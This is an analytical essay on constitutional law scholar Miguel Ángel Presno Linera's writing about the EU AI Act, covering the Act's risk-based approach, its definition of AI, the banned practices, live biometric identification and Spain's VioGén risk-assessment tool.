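# Miguel Ángel Presno Linera on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

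## Who Presno Linera is and how the AI Act took shape

Miguel Ángel Presno Linera is professor of constitutional law at the University of Oviedo, in northern Spain. Since 2022 he has written about how artificial intelligence affects fundamental rights, and especially about the European Union's general law on AI, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, usually called the AI Act. He approaches the Act as a constitutional lawyer rather than a specialist in technology or product safety, and he judges each draft by whether it protects the rights that constitutions and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights already guarantee.

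Much of this work belongs to a research project he leads on the challenges AI poses for the "social and democratic state under the rule of law", as Spain's constitution defines the country. According to the Universidad de Oviedo's interim report, *Informe cientifico-tecnico intermedio*, the project had €45,000 for the three years from September 2023 to August 2026. By the time of the report, its members had produced 33 publications, including 13 under his name. One member is Anne Meuwese, professor of public law and AI governance at Leiden University, who co-wrote his main article on the final law. Presno Linera also promoted the creation of his university's centre for the study of AI's social impact, which has been active since July 2024.

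### The Act in outline

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas national parliaments have to turn an EU directive into national law. Presno Linera (2023), in *La propuesta de «Ley de inteligencia artificial» europea*, explains why the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, chose a regulation for the AI Act. AI can be part of any product or service that crosses borders, so differing national rules would obstruct trade, and the definition of AI and the bans had to be the same everywhere. The Act's main legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise national laws for the sake of its internal market, although Presno Linera judges it by its protection of rights.

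The Act covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The drafters changed this definition several times. The Act's duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, called a "user" in the Commission's first draft, uses the system in a professional or official capacity. If an American company sells software that ranks job applicants to a Spanish bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act applies to the American company because it binds anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based.

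The Act imposes heavier duties on uses of AI that can do more harm. It bans a few practices outright, including certain kinds of scoring citizens by their social behaviour. High-risk systems, for instance in recruitment, are legal only under conditions that include human oversight. Some other systems have little more than a duty of transparency, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or watching a deepfake. Most other systems have no new obligations. Presno Linera reads this design as an application of the precautionary principle, which lets EU authorities act against a potentially serious harm before science has settled how likely it is.

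### The 2022 book and article

In 2022 Europe had plenty of ethical guidance on AI but very little binding law. Presno Linera (2022) starts from this gap in *Teoría general de los derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*. One of his examples is Spain's Charter of Digital Rights of July 2021, a government document that states that it has no legal force. Two months earlier, Portugal had put a comparable charter into a statute, which requires those who take significant decisions by algorithm to inform the people affected, who can then appeal. Presno Linera wanted principles of this kind turned into enforceable commands and prohibitions, within a European framework that went beyond recommendations. He mentions the dissenting view of the jurist Daniel García San José, who thinks the best international regime for AI would abandon the distinction between binding and non-binding rules. Presno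 Linera does not fully argue the point, but he insists that the main challenge is to subject AI to law, and not just to ethics.

Most of the article is theory. Spanish constitutional doctrine analyses a fundamental right by who holds it, whom it binds, what it protects, what powers it gives the holder and what remedies enforce it, and Presno Linera asks what AI changes in each. He thinks AI changes nothing essential in the individual's claim against the state, but has a larger effect on what lawyers call the objective dimension of rights. This is the idea, which Germany's Constitutional Court set out in its Lüth judgment of 1958, that rights also oblige legislators, officials and judges to protect them throughout the legal order. In 2019, for example, Spain's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let political parties collect data on people's political opinions if they offered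 "adequate guarantees", because the legislature had not said what these were and only it could do so. If the same reasoning holds for AI, regulating it is a constitutional duty and not only a policy choice.

Presno Linera warns that someone may agree to hand over two or three trivial facts, which a company then combines with a vast store of other data to derive new facts ("baby data") that nobody could have expected that person to foresee. People who do not know that such data exist cannot correct or delete them, and he argues that no genuine fundamental right then protects the data. He also worries about bias. Humans discriminate too, but a biased system can reach far more people, and the social controls that restrain human conduct do not restrain it.

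He also asks whether robots could hold rights, following the philosopher David Gunkel, who separates whether they can have rights from whether they should. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested an "electronic personality" for the most advanced robots. By 2020 it considered legal personality for AI unnecessary, because almost any harm results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system. Presno Linera describes this as a move from "can and should" to "can but should not".

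The Commission's proposal for the AI Act was then a year old, and he draws on it more than he criticizes it. He takes his definition of AI from it and welcomes its national supervisory authorities and European AI board as further guarantees of rights, alongside ombudsmen, data protection agencies and the courts. He also adopts its ban on police use of live facial recognition and similar techniques in public places, with its exceptions for finding victims, averting grave threats and tracing suspects. Although he judges the law by the standard of rights, he does not object to the breadth of those exceptions.

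The article announced a book, *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* (Presno Linera, 2022), which repeats the article's theoretical scheme in the last of its three chapters. The long middle chapter is new and covers particular rights, including personal liberty, fair trial, privacy, expression, strikes, elections and access to social benefits. One recurring demand in that chapter is that systems be explainable, because knowing which data a machine holds is not enough without knowing how it weighs them.

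Pérez García (2023), in *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, a review with the same title as the book, calls the book perfect as the handbook it sets out to be. But he thinks some definitions could go deeper, and that beginners may find the middle chapters difficult. He also notes that the book leaves out the right to life, although a hospital might one day let an AI system decide who gets a heart transplant. He expected new legislation to make many of the book's legal foundations obsolete, and this has happened at least to the definition of AI that Presno Linera was using in 2022. Gulías Piñeiro (2024), in a review also titled *Derechos Fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, summarises the book chapter by chapter and makes no criticisms. Both reviewers were at Oviedo, Gulías Piñeiro in a student post in Presno Linera's own department, so their reviews are weak evidence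 of how scholars elsewhere received the book.

### From proposal to law

Presno Linera starts his history in October 2017, when the European Council, made up of the heads of state or government, asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. The first results were non-binding. A coordinated plan followed in December 2018, and in February 2019 the member states' ministers called for ethical guidelines, which they hoped would give European industry a competitive advantage. In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission turned to regulation, with the stated aims of promoting AI and dealing with its risks. Presno Linera finds both aims in the documents from the start.

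The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council, where the national governments sit, and the directly elected Parliament then had to agree on it. The Council settled its position in late 2022, narrowing the definition of AI and altering the lists of banned and high-risk uses. Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 and went further, adding many more bans, rules for the models behind tools such as ChatGPT, and general principles, which Presno Linera calls rather obvious, for all AI systems. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 December 2023. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 12 July 2024.

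Presno Linera finished his 2023 article on 20 November and added some pages in December about the political agreement, before he could see the agreed text. Most of what he describes is therefore Parliament's version, which differs from the law as adopted. For example, he presents the AI Office as an independent EU body with its own legal personality, then reports in the December pages that the deal places it inside the Commission. He acknowledged the uncertainty and expected the governments to weaken some of Parliament's changes, especially those that restricted the police.

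Presno Linera also argues that the proposal was having effects before it was adopted. Spain approved the statute of its AI supervisory agency in August 2023, and in November it set up a scheme in which companies could test their compliance with the draft. The Spanish government's list of systems that could not take part copied the bans of the Commission and the Council, not Parliament's longer list. As examples from abroad, he cites Brazil, whose data protection authority described a Senate bill as similar to the EU proposal, and the United States, where President Biden had issued an executive order on AI in October 2023.

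The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect". Companies that want access to the EU market adopt its strict rules everywhere, and then often press their own governments to impose the same rules on local competitors. Bradford was sceptical that this would happen with AI. Presno Linera concedes that the effect may be weaker than in other fields but does not believe it will stop at the EU's borders. His American example, Biden's order, has since been repealed, as Aba, Balaguer and colleagues (2025) note in *Encuesta sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos fundamentales*, a survey of constitutional lawyers.

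### General-purpose models

Presno Linera wrote in 2023 that if he had to single out one novelty from the final stages, he would "without doubt" name foundation models. These models learn from very large amounts of data and can perform many different tasks, including some they were not specifically trained for. The Commission's 2021 proposal does not mention them, and he says the Council's position doesn't either. The Council did not use the term, but by then it had added provisions on "general purpose AI", which is nearly the same thing.

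Foundation models fit badly into a law that classifies AI by its use. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of what an employer does with it, but a foundation model has no single purpose and can be built into many different products. The makers of those products have no control over how the developer built the model, which Parliament gave as a reason for putting duties on the developer too. Developers would have to assess and reduce possible harms, check the training data for bias, and meet standards of predictability and security. If their models generate text or images, they would also have to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used.

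How far to regulate these models was one of the main disputes in the December 2023 negotiations. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2024) record in *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en Europa* that the models were renamed "general-purpose AI models" during those negotiations. The adopted Act devotes a separate chapter to them. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training content, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them and reduce that risk. The Act therefore has a second scale of risk, based on the model rather than its use.

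Neither article is a reliable guide to the technology. Both state that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, has 170 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although OpenAI did not disclose its size at release.

### Writing about the adopted law

Presno Linera's 2024 article with Meuwese is the first of his main texts written with the final Act available. It compares the Act with the Framework Convention, the treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that the Council of Europe completed in the same months. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, including all 27 EU members. The article's account of the Act's early history comes almost word for word from his 2023 article, but he and Meuwese wrote the comparison together. *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en Europa* (2025), a chapter he wrote alone, covers the same two texts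 under largely the same headings.

He was also one of the seven respondents to the 2025 survey by the journal *Teoría y Realidad Constitucional*. The last of its six questions was about their opinion of the Act and the Framework Convention from the standpoint of fundamental rights. Another respondent, Lorenzo Cotino Hueso of the University of Valencia, complains in Aba and colleagues that constitutional lawyers rarely stress the good AI can do, and argues for a constitutional duty to further technological progress. Francisco Balaguer Callejón, of Granada, is more uneasy. He argues that algorithms replace procedures, which often let people take part in a decision or learn the reasons for it.

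In *Il Regolamento europeo sull’intelligenza artificiale*, Presno Linera (2025) notes that technology companies put visible pressure on the negotiations over the Act. He asks whether the result is a more "apocalyptic" or a more "integrated" regulation, terms he borrows from Umberto Eco. An apocalyptic regulation would put the defence of fundamental rights ahead of everything else. An integrated one would avoid excessive legal obstacles to innovation and accept a certain level of risk in return for AI's benefits.

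## Regulating by risk: his defence and the objections

Presno Linera's defence of the AI Act starts with its method of regulating by risk. In 2023 he argued that a law on AI should match the type and content of its rules to the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems create, and should ban practices whose risk is unacceptable. He calls this a concrete form of the precautionary principle and supports the claim with three precedents. The first is Article 18.4 of the Spanish Constitution, which orders the legislature to limit the use of computing to guarantee citizens' honour, their personal and family privacy and the full exercise of their rights. The other two are European Parliament resolutions, one from 2017 asking that robotics research respect the precautionary principle and one from 2020 calling for the principle to have a central place in any law on AI.

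Article 18.4 is only partly a precedent. It dates from 1978, when few Spaniards had used a computer, and it does not make the legislature wait for proof of harm. But it does not mention uncertainty or degrees of risk, and a legislature could comply with it by giving everyone the same rights against every computer system, regardless of its risk.

### How precautionary the Act is

The European Commission explained how it understood the precautionary principle in a communication of February 2000. The treaty at the time mentioned the principle only in connection with the environment, but the EU was already applying it to consumer policy and to human, animal and plant health. According to the Commission, authorities may invoke the principle only against a potential risk, and never to justify an arbitrary decision. They must first identify the possible harmful effects, evaluate the available scientific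 data and determine how uncertain the science is. They must also consider the consequences of doing nothing and let interested parties take part. Any action they take must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures, and they must weigh its costs and benefits and revise it as the science advances.

Presno Linera reproduces these conditions in a footnote, which reappears in his 2024 article with Anne Meuwese, but neither article checks the Act against them. This omission matters because the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (Article 3(2)), so someone has to estimate a probability, while precaution is meant for cases in which nobody can do that with confidence. In a passage Presno Linera quotes, the Commission justified its 2021 proposal as proportionate because it imposes burdens only where an AI system is likely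 to bring high risks, which also requires estimating a probability.

Gallego Arce (2024), in *Derecho e inteligencia artificial en la Unión Europea*, recalls the Collingridge dilemma. In the early stages of a technology, nobody has enough information to predict its consequences, and by the time that information arrives, the technology is so entrenched that it is very hard to control. For example, ChatGPT was already in wide use by the time Parliament added its rules for general-purpose models to the Act.

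Still, parts of the Act do work in a precautionary way. It lists the banned practices and the high-risk uses in advance, so an authority need not show that a particular recruitment program has harmed anyone before its provider has to meet the conditions. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must:

- identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- estimate the risks of intended use and of foreseeable misuse;
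- add any risks that come to light after the system is on sale;
- adopt measures against them.

The provider repeats this cycle for as long as the system is in use, which is a sensible way to deal with what nobody could know at the start. But the Act is precautionary only about dangers its drafters had already thought of, so a use that is on none of its lists is free of these duties, however uncertain its effects.

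Much then depends on who draws up the lists, and how. José Tudela Aranda, a lawyer at the parliament of Aragón and another respondent in the survey by Aba and colleagues, approves of the balance between prevention and innovation and thinks unacceptable risks are fairly easy to identify. But he calls "high risk" a highly subjective concept that is bound to cause trouble when applied.

Presno Linera's colleague Cotino Hueso (2025) offers a better argument for regulating by risk than Presno Linera's precedents. In *Encuesta*, Cotino Hueso's own copy of his survey answers, he argues that AI often harms groups and whole societies, and that the traditional view of a right as an individual's claim does not capture this. He compares this "social damage" with damage to the environment. If a biased system makes thousands of people slightly worse off, few of them will notice and fewer will sue. On this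 view, precautionary rules protect them better than lawsuits after the harm, for much the same reason as with pollution.

Presno Linera and Meuwese conclude that the drafters of the Act and of the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, chose the risk-based approach "con buen criterio" (with good judgement). They argue that it fits the aim of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. They do not compare it with other designs, such as a law built around the rights of the people affected.

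### The definition of AI and its gap

These duties apply only if the software is an "AI system", and the meaning of that term changed several times. In 2018 the Commission's coordinated plan described AI as systems that behave intelligently, analysing their surroundings and acting with some autonomy. The 2021 proposal used a more technical definition, covering software that used one of the techniques listed in an annex and produced content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.

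In late 2022 the Council limited the definition of AI to machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge, to distinguish AI more clearly from ordinary software. It did so by dropping the third group in the Commission's annex, which covered statistical, search and optimisation methods. Presno Linera describes this as the moment when machine learning became a criterion, which is not quite right, because the annex already included it.

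Parliament abandoned the list of techniques in June 2023. Its version covered any machine-based system with some autonomy that generates outputs for "explicit or implicit" objectives, so humans no longer had to define the objectives. The final text of 2024 keeps most of this, but adds that the system may go on adapting after deployment and must *infer* from its inputs how to produce its outputs. The Framework Convention has almost the same definition, because the drafters of both texts took theirs from the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose AI principles date from 2019.

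Inference is now the decisive element. Mario Hernández Ramos of the Complutense University of Madrid, another respondent in Aba and colleagues, says it was controversial in the drafting of both texts. According to the Act's preamble, inference goes beyond basic data processing. Suppose a social security office uses a program that refuses a benefit whenever an applicant's income exceeds a fixed sum. The program infers nothing, since it only applies a rule that officials wrote. If the office instead trains a program on past cases to predict which applicants are committing fraud, that program is an AI system.

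Presno Linera and Meuwese point out that the Act and the Convention do not cover systems that run only on rules written beforehand by people. They want national authorities to provide an adequate legal response to these systems, which is sometimes lacking. This is a good point from the standpoint of rights, because wrongly losing a benefit is no less harmful when the faulty program is simple, and the state may run such a program on millions of people. VioGén, which the Spanish police use to estimate the danger to victims of gender-based violence, is a likely example of such a system.

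The gap is somewhat narrower than their conclusion suggests. The preamble, which they summarise, also counts systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts as AI. Most AI worked this way between the 1950s and the 1990s, so the Act may cover an old-fashioned expert system even though people wrote all its rules. Outside the Act, EU data protection law still restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing, whatever the technique. Cotino Hueso adds that courts in the Netherlands, Germany, France, Slovakia and Wales have stopped the use of automated or AI systems for lack of adequate legislation. These rulings support the call for national law, since judges had to act where legislatures had not.

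An earlier draft of the Convention would have closed much of the gap. In July 2023 it covered "any algorithmic system" that used statistical or other mathematical methods and helped or replaced human decision-making. Presno Linera noted at the time how different this was from the EU's definition. The drafters later replaced it with the OECD's wording to promote common terms worldwide. Presno Linera's 2025 chapter on the same two texts does not mention the gap in its conclusions.

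### A market law that protects rights

The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. It based the Act mainly on its power over the internal market (Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union) and partly on Article 16, which concerns data protection. Hernández Ramos argues in Aba and colleagues that this limits the Act, because the EU cannot use market powers to regulate the full effects of AI on rights, democracy and the rule of law. He points out that Article 1 of the Act includes democracy and the rule of law as if they were fundamental rights. He also finds the text convoluted, because it combines the protection of rights with a certification scheme for products.

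That scheme comes from EU product-safety law. Makers of lifts or toys check them against technical standards and add the CE mark before selling them, and the authorities withdraw dangerous products from sale. The Act extends this method to high-risk AI. In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Marco Almada and Anca Radu object that such a law only partly safeguards some of the values the EU wants to protect, including fundamental rights. Engineers can measure in advance how much load a lift cable will bear, but whether a system for allocating school places discriminates unlawfully, or whether surveillance of a public square is proportionate, depends much more on who uses it, on whom and for what reason.

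Presno Linera and Meuwese report this objection in a single paragraph and note that it concerns a provisional version of the Act, but they don't reply in detail. One sentence in their conclusions could be read as a reply. It praises an effort centred on human rights, democracy and the rule of law "y no tanto en la economía y el mercado" (and not so much on the economy and the market). But the sentence follows a passage about both the Act and the Convention, so it is unclear which of them they mean. Presno Linera settled this a year later, when he applied the same words to the Convention alone in his survey answer and again in his 2025 chapter.

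He now takes a less enthusiastic view of the Act. In Aba and colleagues, he writes that fundamental rights are very present in it, "at least in theory". He counts 96 references to them, 51 of which are in the preamble, and 356 uses of the word "market". He concludes that the Act is oriented towards the market and the safety of AI products, and that protecting rights is a condition on that aim. He thinks the condition matters because it separates the European model from the American and Chinese ones. His view is close to what Almada and Radu had argued, though he does not mention them.

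The word count is weak evidence, because "placing on the market" and "market surveillance authority" are technical terms that recur throughout any product law, even one that protects people very well. His other evidence is stronger. The Act bans the use of some AI systems in the EU because they violate fundamental rights, yet it allows companies there to export them. A legislature that cared about these rights for their own sake would find that hard to defend. It was also avoidable, since Parliament's 2023 amendments would have applied the Act to providers and distributors in the EU that put banned systems on sale elsewhere. Presno Linera described this proposal at the time as a new way of "exporting" the effects of EU rules. He also notes that the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

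The Act's treatment of high-risk systems seems reasonable to him, but he finds the bans "un tanto decepcionante" (somewhat disappointing) because they sometimes subordinate rights to security policy or, apparently, to the wish not to slow down European technology. The 2025 chapter repeats this almost word for word and adds that the Article 27 requirement to assess effects on rights is welcome.

Most of the other respondents view the Act more favourably. Francisco Balaguer Callejón accepts the objection that the EU protects rights through its power over the market, but replies that this is what gives the Act its great practical force. In a global economy, he argues, the main conflicts over rights have moved from production to consumption, so whoever regulates the market can control companies that national constitutions no longer reach. This is a good answer for companies. It helps less when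 the threat comes from the state, such as police scanning faces in a square, because the police don't depend on customers.

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso also concedes that the method comes from private law and product safety, but still considers it a notable advance. He warns that dense bureaucracy and technical obligations may discourage investment in European AI, which is nearly the opposite of Presno Linera's worry, though he too thinks the bans could have been better and left less to interpretation. Ana Aba Catoira of the University of A Coruña welcomes both texts, but observes that the Act, unlike the EU's data protection regulation, does not centre on the people affected or give them a specific set of guarantees. Lucrecio Rebollo Delgado, of Spain's distance-learning university UNED, warns that it would be naive to assume a law will be applied just because it has been published. Presno Linera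 is the only one of the seven who raises the issue of exports, and his criticism of the bans is among the sharpest in the survey.

### What the Framework Convention could add

The Convention differs from the Act in almost every structural respect. It has 36 articles, while the Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes. It addresses states, whereas the Act directly binds providers and deployers. The Act consists largely of rules, which providers and deployers either obey or break. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned practice. The Convention consists largely of principles, which states can fulfil to varying degrees. Each state chooses how to do so, including whether to apply the Convention directly to private companies or pursue its aims with them in another way.

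Even so, Presno Linera and Meuwese believe, for several reasons, that the Convention could improve the protection of rights inside the EU. Article 16 requires states to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems of any type, not only high-risk ones, and to consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The Convention also gives the people affected certain rights and ways to defend them before independent authorities. Lawyers could draw concrete obligations from its principles, as they have done for decades with data protection principles. Where national law permits, a court could find that a state had violated an article of the Convention that is precise enough to apply directly. The European Court of Human Rights will probably use the Convention as an aid to interpretation, although the text does not mention that court.

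Much of this conflicts with a statement by the Commission. When proposing in June 2024 that the EU sign the Convention, the Commission said that the EU should apply it exclusively through the AI Act, which "fully harmonises" the rules on AI systems, and through other existing EU law. Presno Linera and Meuwese quote the statement to show that the Convention's principles need the Act to make them concrete, but they do not reconcile it with their hope that the Convention will add something. If the EU applies the Convention only through existing law, the Convention creates no new duties for systems below the high-risk threshold. Full harmonisation also leaves member states little room to add their own duties for systems the Act covers, apart from exceptions such as rules that favour workers.

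The Convention still influences judges, but slowly and in ways that are hard to predict. The Act and the Convention also differ less on remedies than they seem to, because the final Act lets anyone complain to the supervisory authority about a breach and entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems (Articles 85 and 86). The Convention has its own exceptions for national security and defence, which Presno Linera does not mention when he criticises those of the Act.

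The survey respondents disagree about the Convention's value. Hernández Ramos, in Aba and colleagues, considers it the necessary complement to the Act, because it is not bound by the limits of the EU's powers and countries far from Europe can join. Cotino Hueso thinks its value may be more symbolic than legal, and sees the immediate signatures of Israel and the United States as a sign of this. He calls the Convention the lyric poetry and the Act the prose. For someone in Spain, the Act matters more, at least for now. The Convention is more useful in countries such as Moldova and Georgia, which signed it and have no AI Act.

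The two texts may also spread in different ways. The "Brussels effect" works through the market. Presno Linera and Meuwese cite data protection, where Facebook and Microsoft announced in 2018 that they would follow the EU's rules and Japan had created an independent agency to fit in with them. They also imagine a "Strasbourg effect", named after the seat of the Council of Europe, in which states choose to join the Convention. Almada and Radu see a danger in the Brussels effect. If other countries copy the Act, they will copy a product-safety law that only partly protects rights, and the EU has made this worse by pressing for a Convention along the same lines. A strong Brussels effect could then leave people abroad with less protection than the EU says it wants for them.

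## Banned practices and predictive policing

Presno Linera's disappointment with the AI Act centres on the bans in Article 5, which the EU institutions disputed until the last night of negotiations. The Commission proposed four bans in 2021. Presno Linera counts nine in the amendments that Parliament adopted in June 2023. The final article has eight, which have applied since 2 February 2025.

| Practice | Commission (2021) | Parliament (2023) | Final Article 5 (2024) |
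|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Ban on subliminal techniques | Wider ban, including deceptive techniques | As in Parliament's text |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | Ban, for age or disability | Wider ban, including social or economic situation | Ban, for age, disability, and social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone |
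| Live biometric identification in public places | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, with three exceptions |
| Biometric identification from recordings | High-risk | Ban, unless a court authorises a search over a serious crime | High-risk, with authorisation |
| Inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | No ban | Ban | Narrower ban, with an exception for police |
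| Building face databases by mass scraping | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Inferring emotions | No ban | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education only |
| Predicting who will commit crimes | High-risk | Ban | Ban only on predictions based solely on profiling or personality |

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply only if significant harm is likely. The Commission had required physical or psychological harm, so the bans might not have covered a program that tricked people out of their savings. The ban on social scoring covers rating people over time by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. A town hall would break this ban if it refused a family a nursery place because a program rated the parents as unreliable tenants.

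Article 5 bans systems that use biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the shape of a face) to guess someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. It also bans indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database. An employer may not use software to detect anger in the voices of call-centre staff, except for medical or safety reasons.

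Parliament's additions survived better where they bind companies and employers than where they bind the police and border guards, who may still use emotion recognition, for example. This supports the later complaint by Presno Linera and Meuwese that the bans sometimes put security policy ahead of rights.

The EU has since added two prohibitions to Article 5, neither of which concerns police work, through a July 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They cover apps that make fake nude images of people and systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps and AI systems*. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

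### Live biometric identification

A live identification system compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted people and alerts the police within seconds. The Commission proposed three exceptions for the police, concerning victims, grave threats and suspects, but Parliament deleted them, making the ban total. In November 2023 Presno Linera wrote that it remained to be seen whether the total ban would survive, and in December he expected negotiators to allow such systems with precautions. Presno Linera and Meuwese later listed the ban among the main differences that the December talks had to settle.

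He was right, because the three exceptions returned. Under the final Article 5, the police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary to:

- search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- locate or identify someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

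The exception for suspects is narrower than the Commission's, which covered 32 kinds of crime if the maximum sentence was at least three years. The police must assess the effects on rights before using the system, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the data if it is refused. These uses are allowed only in member states that have passed a law permitting them, and any state may keep the total ban that Parliament wanted but did not get for all of Europe.

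Parliament had also wanted to ban identification from recorded footage, unless a court had authorised a search connected with a serious crime. The final Act classes this as high-risk instead. The police need authorisation within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a suspect based on verifiable facts.

### Crime prediction

Parliament's ban on predictive policing covered any AI system that assessed the risk of someone offending or reoffending by profiling them or by evaluating their traits, location or past crimes. Presno Linera thought the negotiators might delete the ban or move these systems to the high-risk list, because he doubted that states would give up all such tools. He quoted the criminal law professor Fernando Miró, who had observed that people now expect the police to prevent thefts and assaults, not just react to them.

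He repeated this forecast in December, after the political agreement, as if the matter were still open. But the Council's press release of 9 December, which he cites, already listed some cases of predictive policing among the banned practices.

The outcome lies between the two possibilities he had mentioned. Article 5 bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime *solely* from a profile or from personality traits and characteristics. The preamble gives nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban does not apply when a system supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime and that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. Most other tools for predicting who will offend are high-risk, so the police may use them under conditions. States kept some of their tools,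 as he had predicted.

The ban covers predictions based "solely" on profiling, so a police force that adds an arrest record to a profile can argue that the ban no longer applies. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, also leave most predictions about places outside the ban. A program that selects streets for officers to patrol is therefore generally legal, even though the patrols affect the people who live there.

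Neither forecast was especially bold, since the Spanish decree of 8 November 2023, which set up the scheme for testing compliance with the draft, already used the shorter list of bans. That list is the Council's version, although Presno Linera describes it as a literal copy of the one the Commission had drawn up and the Council endorsed. The decree protects people made vulnerable by their social or economic situation and allows live identification to prevent threats to critical infrastructure, and neither provision was in the Commission's proposal.

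The decree was good evidence for his forecasts, though he does not make the connection. Spain held the Council presidency in those months and negotiated with Parliament on behalf of all the governments. Its government had put the shorter list into Spanish law a month before the deal.

### The case for a full ban

The EU's data protection authorities made the best-known case against live identification in a joint opinion of June 2021, which called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places. To find one suspect, a system has to scan everyone in view, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The authorities warned that there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running such systems continuously. They also pointed out that identifying people later from a recording can be just as intrusive.

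The final text addresses part of this by requiring each authorisation to limit the use in time, place and the people sought, so a city cannot leave a system running indefinitely. The objection to scanning innocent people remains, because it applies to every authorised search too.

In March 2022, the criminal justice charity Fair Trials, the network European Digital Rights and some forty other organisations asked the EU to ban predictive systems in policing and criminal justice. Their main argument is that police records show whom officers stopped and arrested, not who committed crimes. If officers have searched one neighbourhood more than others, the program will predict more crime there and send them back, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the prediction. The organisations also argue that such systems undermine the presumption of innocence by treating people as suspects before they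 have done anything, and that those affected rarely learn enough to challenge the result.

This argument is strong against patrol maps and lists of likely offenders. It is weaker against Presno Linera's main example of predictive policing, a tool that the police use only after someone has reported a crime, to decide how to protect the victim.

### How VioGén works

The Spanish police have used VioGén in cases of gender-based violence since 2007. A police officer interviews the woman, checks what she says against other sources where possible, and fills in a form about the violence, the man, the woman's circumstances and any children. The program uses the answers to assign a risk level. Each level comes with a set of protective measures, and officers repeat the assessment as the case develops.

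On 30 September 2023, Presno Linera reports, VioGén had 81,319 active cases, meaning cases under police monitoring:

| Level of risk | Active cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No apparent risk | 31,685 | 39.0% |
| Low | 35,715 | 43.9% |
| Medium | 13,028 | 16.0% |
| High | 868 | 1.1% |
| Extreme | 23 | 0.03% |

He considers it the largest system of its kind in the world. He wrote a separate article about it, and Miró-Llinares (2023) introduces that article in *Digitalización y algoritmización de la justicia* as a critical analysis of an algorithmic tool that does not use AI.

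Presno Linera gives the same reason in his article on the Act, which is that VioGén does not learn from the data it processes. He calls it actuarial because it uses statistical models to estimate risk from indicators that experts chose and evaluated. Insurers similarly price a policy using a driver's age and accident record.

The interior ministry uses "actuarial" more strictly. In the protocol issued by its security department, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), an actuarial tool is one whose result professionals cannot change. VioGén is "semi-actuarial" because officers can change the level it calculates. The protocol confirms that the system does not use machine learning and that its cut-off points do not change with use.

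This does not fully settle whether VioGén is AI under the Act. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a study by ten researchers from two universities in Valencia, concludes that it is not, arguing that the Act requires a system to be able to adapt after deployment. But the Act mentions adaptation only as something an AI system *may* do. A better argument for the same conclusion is that people fixed VioGén's rules in advance, although one could reply that a formula derived from past cases still infers a risk from its inputs.

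If VioGén is not AI, the Act does not apply to it. The ministry has suggested that it might later add a learning algorithm, and Martínez Garay also reports plans to introduce some AI. The system would then be high-risk, because the Act's list includes tools the police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Parliament's version of the Act might well have banned VioGén, since the system estimates whether a particular man will attack again, partly from his past violence. Presno Linera thought a total ban unlikely even if VioGén became AI, given its results, and the final text would not ban it.

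### The proportionality test

Presno Linera then examines whether VioGén unduly limits the rights of the alleged aggressor. He uses the three-step test that constitutional courts apply to any limit on a right.

To be suitable, the measures must help achieve a legitimate aim. Presno Linera finds that they do, because they depend on the level of risk and serve to protect the woman's life and physical integrity.

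Necessity requires that no alternative would protect the woman as well while burdening the man less. Presno Linera thinks there is none, at least "in principle". If the risk is high, officers check the man's movements at random and occasionally contact people around him. If it is extreme, they monitor his movements intensively until he is no longer an imminent threat.

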